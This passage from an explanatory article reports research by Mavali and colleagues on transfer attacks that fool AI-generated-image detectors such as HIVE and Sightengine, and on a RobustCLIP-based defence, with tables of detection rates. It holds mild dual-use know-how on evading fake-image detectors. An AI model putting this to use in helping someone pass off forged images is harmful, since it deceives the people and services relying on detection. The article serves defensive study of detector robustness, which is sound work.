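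Mavali and colleagues then tested HIVE through its free web interface. They used all four of their own detectors to calculate the changes and uploaded 200 images.

| Result for HIVE | No attack | Budget of 4/255 | Budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.989 | 0.868 | 0.766 |
| Fakes caught at 5% false positives | 99% | 62% | 30% |

HIVE's staff confirmed the results, which show a weakness in a service whose weights the attackers had never seen. But the drop overstates what a forger would gain, because the attack altered real images too. On the harder of the two image collections, at HIVE's suggested threshold, the detector still caught 72% of the fakes at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 82% at 8/255, so a forger who altered only fakes would have done better with the smaller budget. The detector's accuracy on real images fell from 82% to 69% between the same two budgets.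 Mavali and colleagues suggest that it classified the stronger changes as signs of an artificial image.

In a smaller test in *RAID*, with 50 fakes and a threshold of 0.5, the share of fakes caught by two commercial services fell from 66% to 0% for Sightengine and from 60% to 44% for HIVE. Samples this small can't establish precise rates, but both studies found that attackers can use public detectors as substitutes for commercial ones.

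### Robust CLIP features

An operator has to change the detector itself to resist transfer attacks. Mavali and colleagues tried this with UnivFD, which classifies CLIP features with a single linear layer. They replaced CLIP with RobustCLIP, a version that other researchers had adversarially trained to keep its features stable when someone alters the image. Only the linear layer needed retraining, so the operator doesn't have to adversarially train the detector, and perhaps also avoids the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw when they tried that.

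The table compares the original with two versions of RobustCLIP, trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The attack is the strongest transfer attack, at 8/255.

| Features | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Fakes caught at 5% false positives, no attack | Fakes caught at 5% false positives, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.914 | 0.001 | 65.9% | 0% |
| RobustCLIP, 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.605 | 62.4% | 16.9% |
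| RobustCLIP, 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.722 | 54.4% | 29.7% |

(The paper's text gives 0.689 and 0.757 for the two attacked versions of RobustCLIP, which is higher than its table.)

The improvement is large, and ordinary accuracy drops moderately. But with the more robust version, an operator who allowed 5% false positives would still miss about 70% of the attacked fakes.

The transfer attacks were also the ones used on the original detectors, with substitutes that had not been trained for robustness. Attackers also have access to RobustCLIP, so they could use it to build a closer substitute. Mavali and colleagues present the defence as a preliminary demonstration. Testing it with such a substitute would show how much of the gain remains when the attacker knows about the new features.
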